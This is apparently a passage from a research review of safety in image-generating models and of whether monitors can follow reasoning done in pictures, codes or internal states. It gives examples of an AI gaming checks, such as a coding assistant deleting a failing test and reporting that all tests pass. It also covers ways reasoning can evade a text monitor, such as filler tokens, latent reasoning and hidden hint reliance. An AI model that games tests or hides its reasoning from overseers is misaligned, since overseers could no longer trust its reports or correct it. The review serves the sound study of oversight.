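Aerni and colleagues also tested safety training. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to the rare phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. Feet stood in for content that a developer might want to prohibit. The model refused 89% of requests that named feet but only 24% of requests that used the rare phrase. The rates varied a lot between the three training runs, but the phrase led to fewer refusals in all three.

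Both kinds of request were typed, so this was partly a failure to extend a refusal from one wording to another. Janus-Pro's usual drawing mode, in which the model cannot refuse, gives better evidence about pictures. The safety-trained versions could still draw feet in that mode, so text training had changed what the model said about the request without removing its ability to draw the picture.

A similar split could explain GPT-4o's drawings, if training taught it to write modestly about itself without changing how it draws an AI. Janus-Pro shows that such a split is possible in a much smaller model, but not how OpenAI's training affected GPT-4o.

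### The man with glasses

A model's drawings of itself can be consistent without being accurate. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* reports an experiment in which the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked GPT-4o to draw itself as a human. It kept drawing a bearded, brown-haired white man with glasses, whether Paleka asked for manga, a comic book or a tarot card.

GPT-4o has no face, so these pictures can't be accurate reports. Paleka suggested that OpenAI might have chosen a default person to avoid images of real people, that the man might be an inside joke at the company, or that he might have emerged from the training data. Any of these would make GPT-4o draw the same man repeatedly. Similarly, even hundreds of drawings of GPT-4o resisting would show only that it consistently tends to draw that scene, not why.

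The written answers were less consistent. When a Gizmodo editor asked ChatGPT how it conceived of itself, it described a glowing, shifting entity made of data streams. When a reporter asked the same thing, it called itself "part library, part conversational partner" and said it had no consciousness or emotions. Two conversations are too few to measure anything, but they are a reason not to assume that the text is honest and only the pictures are distorted. Developers train models to talk about themselves in particular ways, so a written promise not to resist could also be a performance.

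### What the model wants

JustisMills proposes a test of whether a bleak picture reflects a lasting state. A depressed person is still depressed while helping someone with homework, so if ChatGPT's comics were true, the internal patterns linked to hopelessness should also be active when it proofreads an email. *AI Self Portraits Aren't Accurate* argues that they almost certainly aren't, because ChatGPT answers most questions cheerfully.

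Commenters on the essay objected that cheerfulness proves little, especially in a system instructed to be cheerful. One wanted researchers to measure the patterns directly. Another cited Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude, in which the pattern most active when someone asked Claude about itself represented people saying "I'm fine" insincerely. JustisMills replied that this result still came from asking the model about itself, and that he would be convinced if the pattern were active nearly all the time. He also conceded that he hadn't proved that AI systems can't be sad.

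The commenters are right that a cheerful answer can't rule out a hidden state, but that doesn't make the comics more reliable. A drawing of resistance is evidence about GPT-4o's goals only if the same tendency appears when nobody has asked for a story about AI. Researchers could look for that tendency in the model's activations, or give the model a task in which it could interfere with a change to its instructions.

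Written self-descriptions have the same problem. For *The Quine Test* (2026), researchers asked ten models to describe themselves, then gave each description to another model to see whether it would make the same choices as the model that wrote it in 110 forced-choice questions about preferences. Ordinary self-descriptions of 100 to 2,000 words didn't reliably help. Those that listed the preferences or set them out as a policy did help, including one by a model that researchers had given an explicit policy to follow. The paper concludes that self-descriptions need independent checks against behaviour before anyone relies on them to explain how a model chooses.

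*Show, not tell* therefore can't establish whether GPT-4o wanted to keep its goals or was content to have them changed, but it does give testers a reason to ask for both text and images. If a developer checks a model's attitude to shutdown only in writing, the result may not predict what the model will draw when a child asks what it thinks about being switched off.

### Later image models

No one appears to have published a replication of *Show, not tell* on a later image model, although OpenAI has released several, including the one in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* from September 2026. The poster experiment found a difference between writing and drawing in ChatGPT-5, but it tested memory of artwork, not what the model conveys about itself.

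Gloomy self-portraits continued to appear. Firstpost's *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* (2026) describes a January 2026 trend in which users typed "Create an image of how I treat you" and posted the results. Some showed chatbots exhausted under piles of paperwork, chained to computers or in revolt. This is weak evidence, because people tend to share the most striking pictures and the prompt invites complaints. The 2025 study was useful because it included a written answer to the same question, which these posts lacked.

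To replicate this properly, researchers would need to ask the same questions and request the answers as plain text, a written comic script, a drawn comic and a plain diagram, repeating each in new conversations with memory switched off. They would also need to save every rewritten prompt and have people score the prompts and the pictures separately for resistance.

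## ChatGPT Images: monitors that read pictures

*UniSAFE* tested GPT-5 with requests for harmful pictures, and all the refusals it recorded came from the system around the model. OpenAI's documents describe much of that system, which includes monitors on the requests its image generators receive and on the pictures they produce. OpenAI's protection therefore doesn't depend on a generator having learned to refuse. In the company's 2026 tests, about 1% to 2% of the prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures led to an unsafe picture that no check stopped.

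### From the request to the finished picture

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a prescription and types, "Put my name on this and change the date." OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, the safety document that accompanied the September 2026 release, describes four stages for such a request.

1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, the system refuses and the image model never receives it.
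2. A monitor checks all the text and images on their way to the image model. If any of them breaks a policy, the process stops.
3. The image model draws the picture.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks a policy.

The typed words look harmless on their own, but the second-stage monitor has access to the image of the prescription. OpenAI also analyses uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits, the kind of combination that models trained only on text often failed to refuse. If that check fails too, the finished picture shows the altered prescription, so the monitor can assess it without interpreting the word "this" in the prompt.

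The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies and the intent behind a prompt. It therefore applies written rules to pictures. The card doesn't describe the training examples, so it's unclear how much of this ability came from text.

Unlike speech in a live call, a picture can wait until the monitor has finished.

### What refusals by the chat model added in 2025

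The first version of this system came with GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. OpenAI wrote in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card that the generator could transform uploaded pictures, imitate photographs and follow detailed instructions much better than its earlier DALL·E models. These abilities also made the generator easier to misuse.

At that time the chat model was the first safeguard, since its safety training could lead it to refuse before calling the image tool. If it called the tool, text and image classifiers checked the prompt. A reasoning monitor and classifiers for child sexual abuse material then checked the finished picture.

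OpenAI measured these layers in two steps, first with only the checks on prompts and pictures, then with the chat model's refusals added. The first score in the table reflects how often the system avoided producing an unsafe picture, and the second reflects how often it avoided refusing a request that its policies allow. Each cell shows the change from the first step to the second.

| Source of the prompts | Avoided unsafe pictures | Avoided needless refusals |
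|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to get around the safeguards | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the testers' prompts, the rate of unsafe pictures fell by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, while the rate of needless refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. The trade-off was sharpest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where unsafe pictures fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and needless refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

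These refusals are the part of the system closest to ordinary text-based safety training, because the chat model decides from the user's prompt whether to start drawing. They carried over to requests for pictures, but added little to the other checks and often blocked users they should have let through. But the chat model may well have caught many more harmful requests than the 1.6-point gain suggests, because the gain counts only those the other checks missed.

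On prompts reflecting real use, the chat model's refusals made almost no difference, and the system let through more unsafe pictures than it did on hostile prompts. OpenAI drew these prompts from across its safety categories, so the 7% failure rate doesn't apply to all the pictures people made with ChatGPT. Still, ordinary-looking requests can apparently get past checks that stop cruder ones.

### When only the picture holds the answer

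The wording of a request hardly matters for some rules. At launch, OpenAI didn't allow anyone to edit a realistic photo of a child, even to brighten the background. To enforce this rule, software has to estimate from the photo whether the person is a minor.

OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into three groups: realistic adults, realistic children and pictures with no realistic person. On 1,113 pictures of children, it had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80. So it found about 1,080 of them and missed about 33, while the number of pictures it labelled as children was

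1,080 ÷ 0.80 = 1,350

About 270 of those labels were wrong. OpenAI had deliberately tuned the classifier to count doubtful cases as children. A false alarm stops a young-looking adult from editing a holiday photo, which is a small harm compared with the one the rule is meant to prevent.

OpenAI also used a tool from the child-safety organization Thorn to compare every upload with known abuse images, and used Thorn's classifier to look for new ones. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier of abuse images, with guidance on integrating it into a child safety system.

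### Images 2.0: what the model drew before any blocking

A low rate of unsafe pictures can mean that the image model rarely produces them or that the monitors catch them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) separates the two. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts meant to elicit violations, had a grading model judge each picture ten times, and took the consensus. It then checked which of the violating pictures its safeguards would have caught from either the prompt or the picture.

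OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, where the model reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. The first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught from the picture | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
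| Caught from the prompt | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The picture check was better in both modes. With the prompt check alone, 156 of the 685 violating pictures in standard mode would have reached the user, as would more than half of those in thinking mode. The prompt check was still worth having, because in standard mode it caught 60 violations that the picture check missed, while the picture check caught 129 that the prompt check missed. The prompt might help more when a picture shows a real person in an invented scandal, because the name in the prompt makes clear who the picture is meant to show.

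Thinking mode cut the share of violating pictures by about 70%. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of carrying it out. This is a model-level safeguard, even though the model doesn't refuse. If the model does this reasoning in words before drawing, this may be a way for text-based safety to carry over to pictures, but OpenAI doesn't say what form the training examples took.

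The violations that remained in thinking mode were harder to catch, especially from the prompt, probably because the model had already dealt with the obvious requests. In the end the two modes let through almost the same share of unsafe pictures:

27 ÷ 3,112 ≈ 0.87% and 58 ÷ 6,944 ≈ 0.84%

A stronger safeguard in one layer can therefore lower the next layer's catch rate. Thinking mode was no less safe, even though its catch rate was lower (87.5% versus 96.1%).

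The catch rates depend on the grading model. If that model and the monitor both miss an obscure hate symbol, the picture counts as harmless and doesn't lower the monitor's score. Human graders could have estimated how often this happened, but OpenAI reports no such check.

OpenAI also does not report how many of the 2,427 harmless pictures in standard mode its checks would have blocked. Its headline measure, the share of safe outputs, was 99.1%, but a system that blocked every picture would score 100%. OpenAI published scores for needless refusals in 2025, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain none.

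### Images 2.5: results for each kind of harm

OpenAI's Images 2.5 card, published on 8 September 2026, covers two models, Sunburst and the faster Flare. It classifies each hostile prompt by outcome: the user gets a safe picture, the safeguards block the request, or an unsafe picture gets through. The first three columns of figures are for Sunburst.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
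|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
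| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of the differences in unsafe pictures between the new models and Images 2.0 was statistically significant. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two models prompt by prompt and counts only the prompts on which their results differ. If the models were equally safe, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favour either model.

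The sexual content row shows how little such a test can detect when failures are rare. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit 193, with one unsafe picture from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. If these came from five different prompts, the chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would be

2 × (1 + 5) ÷ 2⁵ = 37.5%

So even a fourfold drop could easily be luck. OpenAI would need a much larger set of prompts to show that Sunburst is safer on sexual content.

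There is better evidence that the new models produced more safe pictures and had fewer requests blocked. Sunburst gave a safe picture for 77.0% of all prompts, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0, and the safeguards blocked 21.9%, down from 23.1%. Both differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so about three would be significant by chance if nothing had changed, but 12 were.

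The wrongdoing category, which covers violent and non-violent crimes, was the only one in which both new models had a higher rate of unsafe pictures than Images 2.0. The differences were tiny, but the rate was high for all three models. For Sunburst, unsafe pictures reached the user on about a fifth of the wrongdoing prompts that didn't end in a safe picture:

2.86 ÷ (10.2 + 2.86) ≈ 22%

The figure for sexual content was 0.6%. Fake receipts are probably harder for a monitor to judge than nudity, which is visible in the picture, because even if the monitor can read every word, the harm depends on how the receipt is used.

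### What a blocked request leaves unknown

Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts in the sexual content category, and only 10.4% ended in a safe picture. In every other category, at least 72% of prompts ended in a safe picture. OpenAI's protection against sexual pictures therefore relies heavily on blocking.

The table can't show whether Sunburst would have drawn a sexual picture for 89.1% of the prompts. OpenAI labels the outcome for these prompts "unsafe generation blocked", but its definition covers any prompt that the safeguards stopped from producing a picture. The system can refuse a request before the image model receives it, which leaves no picture to judge.

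If the safeguards block 89 of 100 sexual prompts, the image model alone might have drawn unsafe pictures for all 89, or for only 30, with fully clothed people in the other 59. Both cases would give the same row in the table, but a monitor failure would do about three times as much damage in the first. In the second, the safeguards would also be blocking 59 requests that would have produced harmless pictures.

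The April test could tell these cases apart because OpenAI generated the pictures first and applied the checks afterwards. In that test, 22.0% of the pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode violated a policy. In the September table, the blocked and unsafe outcomes for Images 2.0 add up to 24.7%. These figures are close, which suggests that most of the blocked prompts might have led to violating pictures. But OpenAI didn't publish the April results by category, so we can't tell from them whether this is true for sexual content.

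The same model also got different scores in the two cards. OpenAI reported that 0.87% of hostile prompts to Images 2.0 in standard mode led to an unsafe picture in April, and 1.64% in September. The test, the grading or the safeguards may have changed in between.

### Moving pictures in Images 2.6

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can also make short animated GIFs. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), the model draws a sheet of successive frames, which software then plays in a loop.

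Animation gives a monitor a new problem because frames that look innocent separately could form a threatening or obscene gesture when played in order. For example, one frame might show a person with an arm at their side and another the same person with the arm raised. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that a violation can arise from the motion or the order of frames. OpenAI added restrictions for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but conceded that violations in motion are still hard to detect. A monitor that can read every frame may still need training on sequences, just as a monitor for words and pictures needs to consider both together.

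Arab 48 reports that OpenAI tested the new release on 3,077 difficult prompts. Unsafe results got past the safeguards 1.72% of the time with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. Both rates are higher than those in the September card (1.09% and 1.41%), but OpenAI ran the 2.5 models in the same comparison and found no significant overall difference. Arab 48 describes this as an image evaluation and gives no separate rate for GIFs, so the figures are weak evidence about the problem that is new in this release.

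OpenAI warns that none of these rates applies to everyday use. The amount of use still matters, because people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one image in 10,000 came from a prompt as hostile as those in the test, that would be 400,000 images a week, and at Sunburst's rate nearly 7,000 of them would be unsafe and reach the user.

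Once a picture has left the system, OpenAI can only help others recognize where it came from. In 2025 it attached C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin. It added an invisible watermark with Images 2.0 and adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, for Images 2.5. These marks can help expose a fake photograph, but they don't prevent harm from a picture that is harmful even when people know a machine made it.

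### Rewriting and blocking in other image models

Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. The closest come from *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation that used the T2ISafety benchmark. It rated 52% of the results from Google's Nano Banana Pro as safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both models did badly on violent and disturbing content.

The testers report that Nano Banana Pro tends to modify a prompt to make the picture safer, which resembles what OpenAI reports for thinking mode. They say Seedream mostly blocks or complies, and when a request gets past its filters, the result tends to be highly toxic or disturbing. A developer that relies on blocking has little other protection when the filter fails, so the 89.1% figure for sexual content is a reason for OpenAI to publish what its image model would draw.

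The safe rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 98% or 99%, because the prompts and judges were different and OpenAI tested its own safeguards on prompts it had written. Running all three companies' products on the same prompts would show how much of the gap is real.

### A monitor for biological risk

A picture can also contain instructions. An infographic with labels and numbered steps may hold as much information as a written answer, so the image monitor has to process the text and the diagram and classify whether together they would help someone do harm.

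For Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to elicit pictures that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess them. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the pictures accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with High biological capability, a level in its Preparedness Framework for severe risks. It also wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy, which the monitor applies to all of the image model's inputs and outputs.

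OpenAI says this monitor has recall and precision comparable to its similar live systems for text. If so, it is a rare case of monitoring that works about equally well on images and text. However, in the April card, OpenAI mentions a test set of 772 images that fell into the risk category but doesn't give the recall or precision for either images or text. In September, OpenAI repeated the claim for Images 2.5 without giving those figures or the size of the test set.

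A set of 772 images is large enough for a useful estimate. If the monitor had caught 90% of them, the margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 772) ≈ 2 percentage points

Precision also depends on which harmless pictures are in the test, as it did for the voice classifier, and OpenAI doesn't describe any. A fair comparison with text would need images and written answers of similar difficulty, such as infographics and the same information typed out.

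In addition to running the live monitor, OpenAI uses human reviewers and reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology to review conversations afterwards. This review includes the image monitor's findings. Someone who gets one dangerous picture past the monitor could still lose their account if a pattern of misuse emerges.

### Answers written inside pictures

OpenAI built its tests of dangerous knowledge for models that answer in text. An image model returns only a picture, so OpenAI normally has no text to grade. For Images 2.5, OpenAI told the model to draw a picture containing its written reasoning, in a scratchpad, and a final answer. OpenAI then graded the final answer with the same criteria it uses for language models.

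For a harmless question such as "What is 17 × 6?", the picture might look like a sheet of paper with "10 × 6 = 60" and "7 × 6 = 42" near the top and "Answer: 102" at the bottom. The grade would depend only on the last line.

Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High level for biology or cybersecurity, although OpenAI published no scores. It kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. That seems sensible, because this test and the expert's assessment in April measured different things. A model might fail a difficult biology question and still draw a clear diagram of something it had seen in training.

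A wrong answer can also be a drawing error. Suppose that the model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and writes a known answer legibly 80% of the time. If the two are unrelated, its score would be

0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

The model would look less capable than it is, and the next version could cross a threshold just by rendering text better. OpenAI could correct for this by giving the model the answers to some questions and asking it only to copy them into a picture, but the card mentions no such control.

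The cybersecurity test is a change from April, when OpenAI argued that an image model couldn't create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. By September, it kept that argument only for AI self-improvement, the third risk in its framework. A picture of code can't run, but a person can retype the code, and many tools can extract it in seconds.

OpenAI graded only the final answers, so its results don't show whether the working in the scratchpad helped the model reach them. An image model might produce a plausible page of working that has no influence on its final answer. Asking the same questions with and without the scratchpad would show whether using it improves the scores.

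## Reasoning that is not written in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads that reasoning and flags anything harmful. For example, if a coding assistant writes, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll delete the test that detects it," the monitor can flag the plan before the assistant acts, even if the assistant would have reported only that all the tests pass. If the assistant had worked out the same plan in a diagram or in internal numbers, a monitor that reads only text would have had nothing to flag.

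No one appears to have published a test of whether a monitor can catch harmful reasoning in pictures or speech that a model generates as it thinks. The nearest evidence comes from text models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Researchers could often detect the behaviour they were looking for, but the best methods needed access to the model's internals, and some of them failed on new questions.

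### What monitoring depends on

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give five conditions. The model must produce written reasoning and need it for complex problems. The reasoning must be readable, and it must match what the model actually computes. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour when it appears there. Finally, reading the reasoning must help, which Davies and Bearman call uplift:

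uplift = monitor's performance with the reasoning − its performance with the actions alone

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, argues that a model's written reasoning doesn't have to match its actual reasoning perfectly. The model can leave things out or reason silently about harmless matters, as long as it can't plan something dangerous without leaving readable signs. A developer would have to show that the model can't do the dangerous task without written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch the model using that reasoning to do the task. Schulz also accepts reasoning in other forms if someone can translate it into language.

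The first of these claims is getting harder to make. OpenAI reported that its September 2026 model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor in this way than earlier models and could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman say that press reports attributed this to a design that does more of the reasoning internally, and that OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. They add that nobody has confirmed that a leading model has replaced written reasoning with internal states.

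### Pictures, codes and internal states

Reasoning without words can take three forms, and a monitor can do something different with each.

- **Intermediate pictures.** A model might draw a route on a maze and then continue in words. A multimodal monitor can view the drawing.
- **Undecoded image or audio codes.** The model generates codes from a codebook and uses them directly, and nobody turns them into a picture or sound. A text monitor would see only index numbers, unless the codes were words like SPAE's. A developer with the matching decoder could usually recover something to look at or listen to.
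- **Continuous internal states.** The model passes vectors to itself. They have no codebook, and usually no decoder.

Researchers call the last of these latent reasoning, although some also use the term for undecoded codes. *CALR* (2026), for example, discusses visual reasoning in both continuous features and discrete codes. In the continuous kind, as *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) describes it, the model uses its final internal vector as the next input instead of picking a token. It often does this for a fixed number of steps before it returns to writing.

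Developers of voice assistants have a strong reason to avoid written reasoning, because a caller waits in silence while the model produces it. *AURAL* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of two speech models with continuous vectors. The models stayed competitive with versions that reasoned in writing, and they began their answers 11.8 times sooner on average.

### Whether the intermediate steps matter

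A monitor gains little from viewing a picture that doesn't affect the answer. *ThinkMorph* (2025) introduced a model that mixes drawings with written reasoning. In *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026), Lu, Tao and colleagues (not the team behind SEA) tested what the model's drawings contribute by leaving out the drawing while keeping the question and the earlier text the same.

On mazes, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2%, so the drawing evidently held much of the plan. On jigsaw puzzles, charts and a set of questions about photos, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. On a test of finding small details, it rose from 58.1% to 64.9%. For 41% of the questions in one jigsaw test, the model stated an answer before it started drawing, and it almost never changed that answer. A monitor that checks the drawings could therefore have checked the plan for a maze, but for many other questions the drawing would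 only have illustrated an answer the model had already chosen.

The drawings can be useful even when they are rough. ThinkMorph normally refines each one in 49 steps, but it still solved 69.7% of the mazes with eight steps and 39.0% with one. Developers who want faster answers have good reason to use fewer steps, so a monitor needs testing on rough drawings as well as finished ones.

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a more open arrangement, in which the model requests an edit to a picture, such as highlighting an object, and separate software makes it, so both the request and the resulting picture can be reviewed. When the researchers gave the models plausible but wrong pictures, the average accuracy of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 63.6% to 50.0% on problems about 3D scenes. The models usually requested a relevant edit, but the software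 often failed to make it correctly. A monitor that read only the requests could therefore misjudge what the model saw.

Continuous states vary just as much in whether they carry useful information. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the internal states of four image models with uninformative ones, and accuracy barely changed. But *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) trained a model whose states did carry information. When the model could access the image only through those states, it scored 70.5%, compared with 43.4% for a version trained without pressure to use them.

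All of these studies measured accuracy, not safety. The closest existing monitor is probably *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which checks the question, reasoning and answer of models that reason about images. The paper reports that the monitor detected unsafe reasoning better than existing safety classifiers, but this result may not apply to models that reason by drawing images.

### Written and latent reasoning compared

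*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) is the most direct comparison of written and latent reasoning. It used versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small text model, that answered directly, wrote out their reasoning, or reasoned in continuous states. The latent versions were trained with either CODI, which trains the states mainly to lead to the right answer, or SIM-CoT, which also trains each state to match one written step.

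The behaviour to detect was reliance on a hint. Each model answered maths problems and general-knowledge questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A response counted as relying on the hint if

answer with hint = hinted answer, and answer without hint ≠ hinted answer

The hinted answer was always correct. A wrong hint would have made the task too easy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer would almost certainly have copied it.

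The models differed greatly in how much they used hints, which would have confused the comparison. Ferreira and colleagues measured this with the total effect:

total effect = share matching the hint when it is present − share matching when it is absent

For CODI on maths, the effect was 30.7% − 55.5% = −24.8 points, so the hint made the model do worse. The researchers therefore trained every model further on examples with hints, saving copies as its reliance on the hints grew. The final CODI copy had a total effect of 94.5% − 54.4% = 40.1 points, close to the 39.1 points of the model with written reasoning. The researchers tested monitors on copies from across this range.

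Every monitor had to judge the response to the hinted question without seeing the answer to the unhinted one. Some monitors were language models trained to detect from text when a response relied on a hint. For the latent models, that text came from the logit lens, which converts an internal state into likely next words. Other monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations as it produces the answer.

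The table shows each monitor's AUROC for distinguishing responses that relied on the hint from those that didn't, where 0.5 again means chance performance. The first figure is for questions like those in training and is calculated from the published change. The second is for a new set of questions.

| Model's reasoning | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | General questions, text monitor | General questions, probe |
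|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Written reasoning helped reveal reliance on hints in maths because it often conflicted with the model's answer. A model might write "12 × 5 = 60" and then answer 75, because 75 was in the hint. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the responses that relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On general questions, the comparable figures were 26% and 7%, since it is easy to write plausible support for almost any answer. When the researchers created mismatches on general questions by swapping in reasoning from unrelated ones, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

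Translating the latent states also helped on maths, raising the monitor's score from about 0.81 with the latent models' answers alone to 0.89. These translations often contained numbers from the calculation. On general questions, the translations were mostly unreadable and didn't help. SIM-CoT's own decoder was no better, and kept producing the same empty phrase about "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. Their results on the original test questions support this. On the new general questions, however, both latent models became much harder to monitor, and the probe for SIM-CoT performed close to chance, while scores for the other models fell by only about 0.05.

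The study also used a single small model, taught it to rely on hints, and trained most of the monitors on labelled examples of that behaviour. A developer looking for an unknown kind of misconduct would have no such examples. None of the models handled images or sound, so the results don't show whether a monitor could follow reasoning in image tokens. Researchers could adapt the method by testing ThinkMorph on maze problems that hint at a route, then comparing monitors given only its words with monitors also given its drawings.

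### Filler tokens

A model can also make progress on a problem while producing text unrelated to it. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, July 2026) asked 13 leading models to answer immediately, with or without a run of irrelevant filler tokens before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, but it still raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Several other models gained little or nothing.

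In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to withhold its answer to a multiplication problem whenever it was odd. With filler, the model followed this rule 44.5% of the time, up from 33.5% without it, and was just as accurate on the other problems. The text contained no sign of the extra calculation. But filler made no significant difference with more complicated rules, and the gains were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning.

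Baherwani and colleagues say they do not claim that filler tokens evade a monitor in realistic cases of misbehaviour. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from hidden reasoning about the question. In one setting, filler helped another model, Qwen3-235B, even when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from using any information from the question.

The finding still matters for Schulz's argument because a test of what a model can do without written reasoning could underestimate the model if the test leaves no room for such computation. A generated picture also takes up many positions in the sequence, so it might help a model in the same way, regardless of what it shows. ThinkMorph's maze results show no sign of this, since a blank grey picture gave 23.5% accuracy, about the same as no picture.

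### Decoding each step

For pictures and codes, the simplest remedy is to decode every intermediate step and show it to a multimodal monitor. The monitor would catch a dangerous plan drawn as a diagram if it understood the diagram. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) warns that a safety classifier can describe an image accurately and still misjudge its safety.

A decoder also shows what codes look or sound like to people, but the model may use them for something else. The filler results are a reason for caution, because meaningless tokens changed the models' answers. To read continuous states, a monitor has to rely on a translation such as the logit lens, which worked much better for sums than for open-ended reasoning.

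### Requiring a written account

A developer could require the model to explain each picture or sound in words, so that an ordinary text monitor could check it. But the explanation is a separate output and can be wrong. The film-poster test by Aerni and colleagues showed that a model can draw something well but describe it badly. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) trained a model to reason in words as if it had intermediate pictures, and the model's reasoning sometimes mentions a "zoomed-in view" that never existed.

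A model's written reasoning can be fluent and still hide what influenced its answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, gave models maths problems printed in images, with a typed hint suggesting a wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length often mentioned the hint, so a monitor told to look for one could often find it. In practice, though, a monitor can seldom be told in advance what misled the model. When the monitor was asked only whether the model had relied on the image or the text, it tended to mistake reasoning based on the hint for a careful reading of the image.

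A voice assistant may talk while it reasons without saying all of its reasoning aloud. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), for example, the assistant gives short progress updates drawn from its reasoning. A monitor that checks only the audio would miss whatever the updates omit, so it should also have the full reasoning.

### Probing activations

Probes can be used before a model writes or draws anything. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni while it processed recordings, before it produced any tokens. One question was which president was forced to resign. The model's transcript of the recording was gibberish and its caption mentioned only politicians in general, but its internal states pointed strongly to "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon". Neither the question nor the answer options mentioned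 Watergate, so a monitor reading the transcript or the answer would have missed that the model had made the connection.

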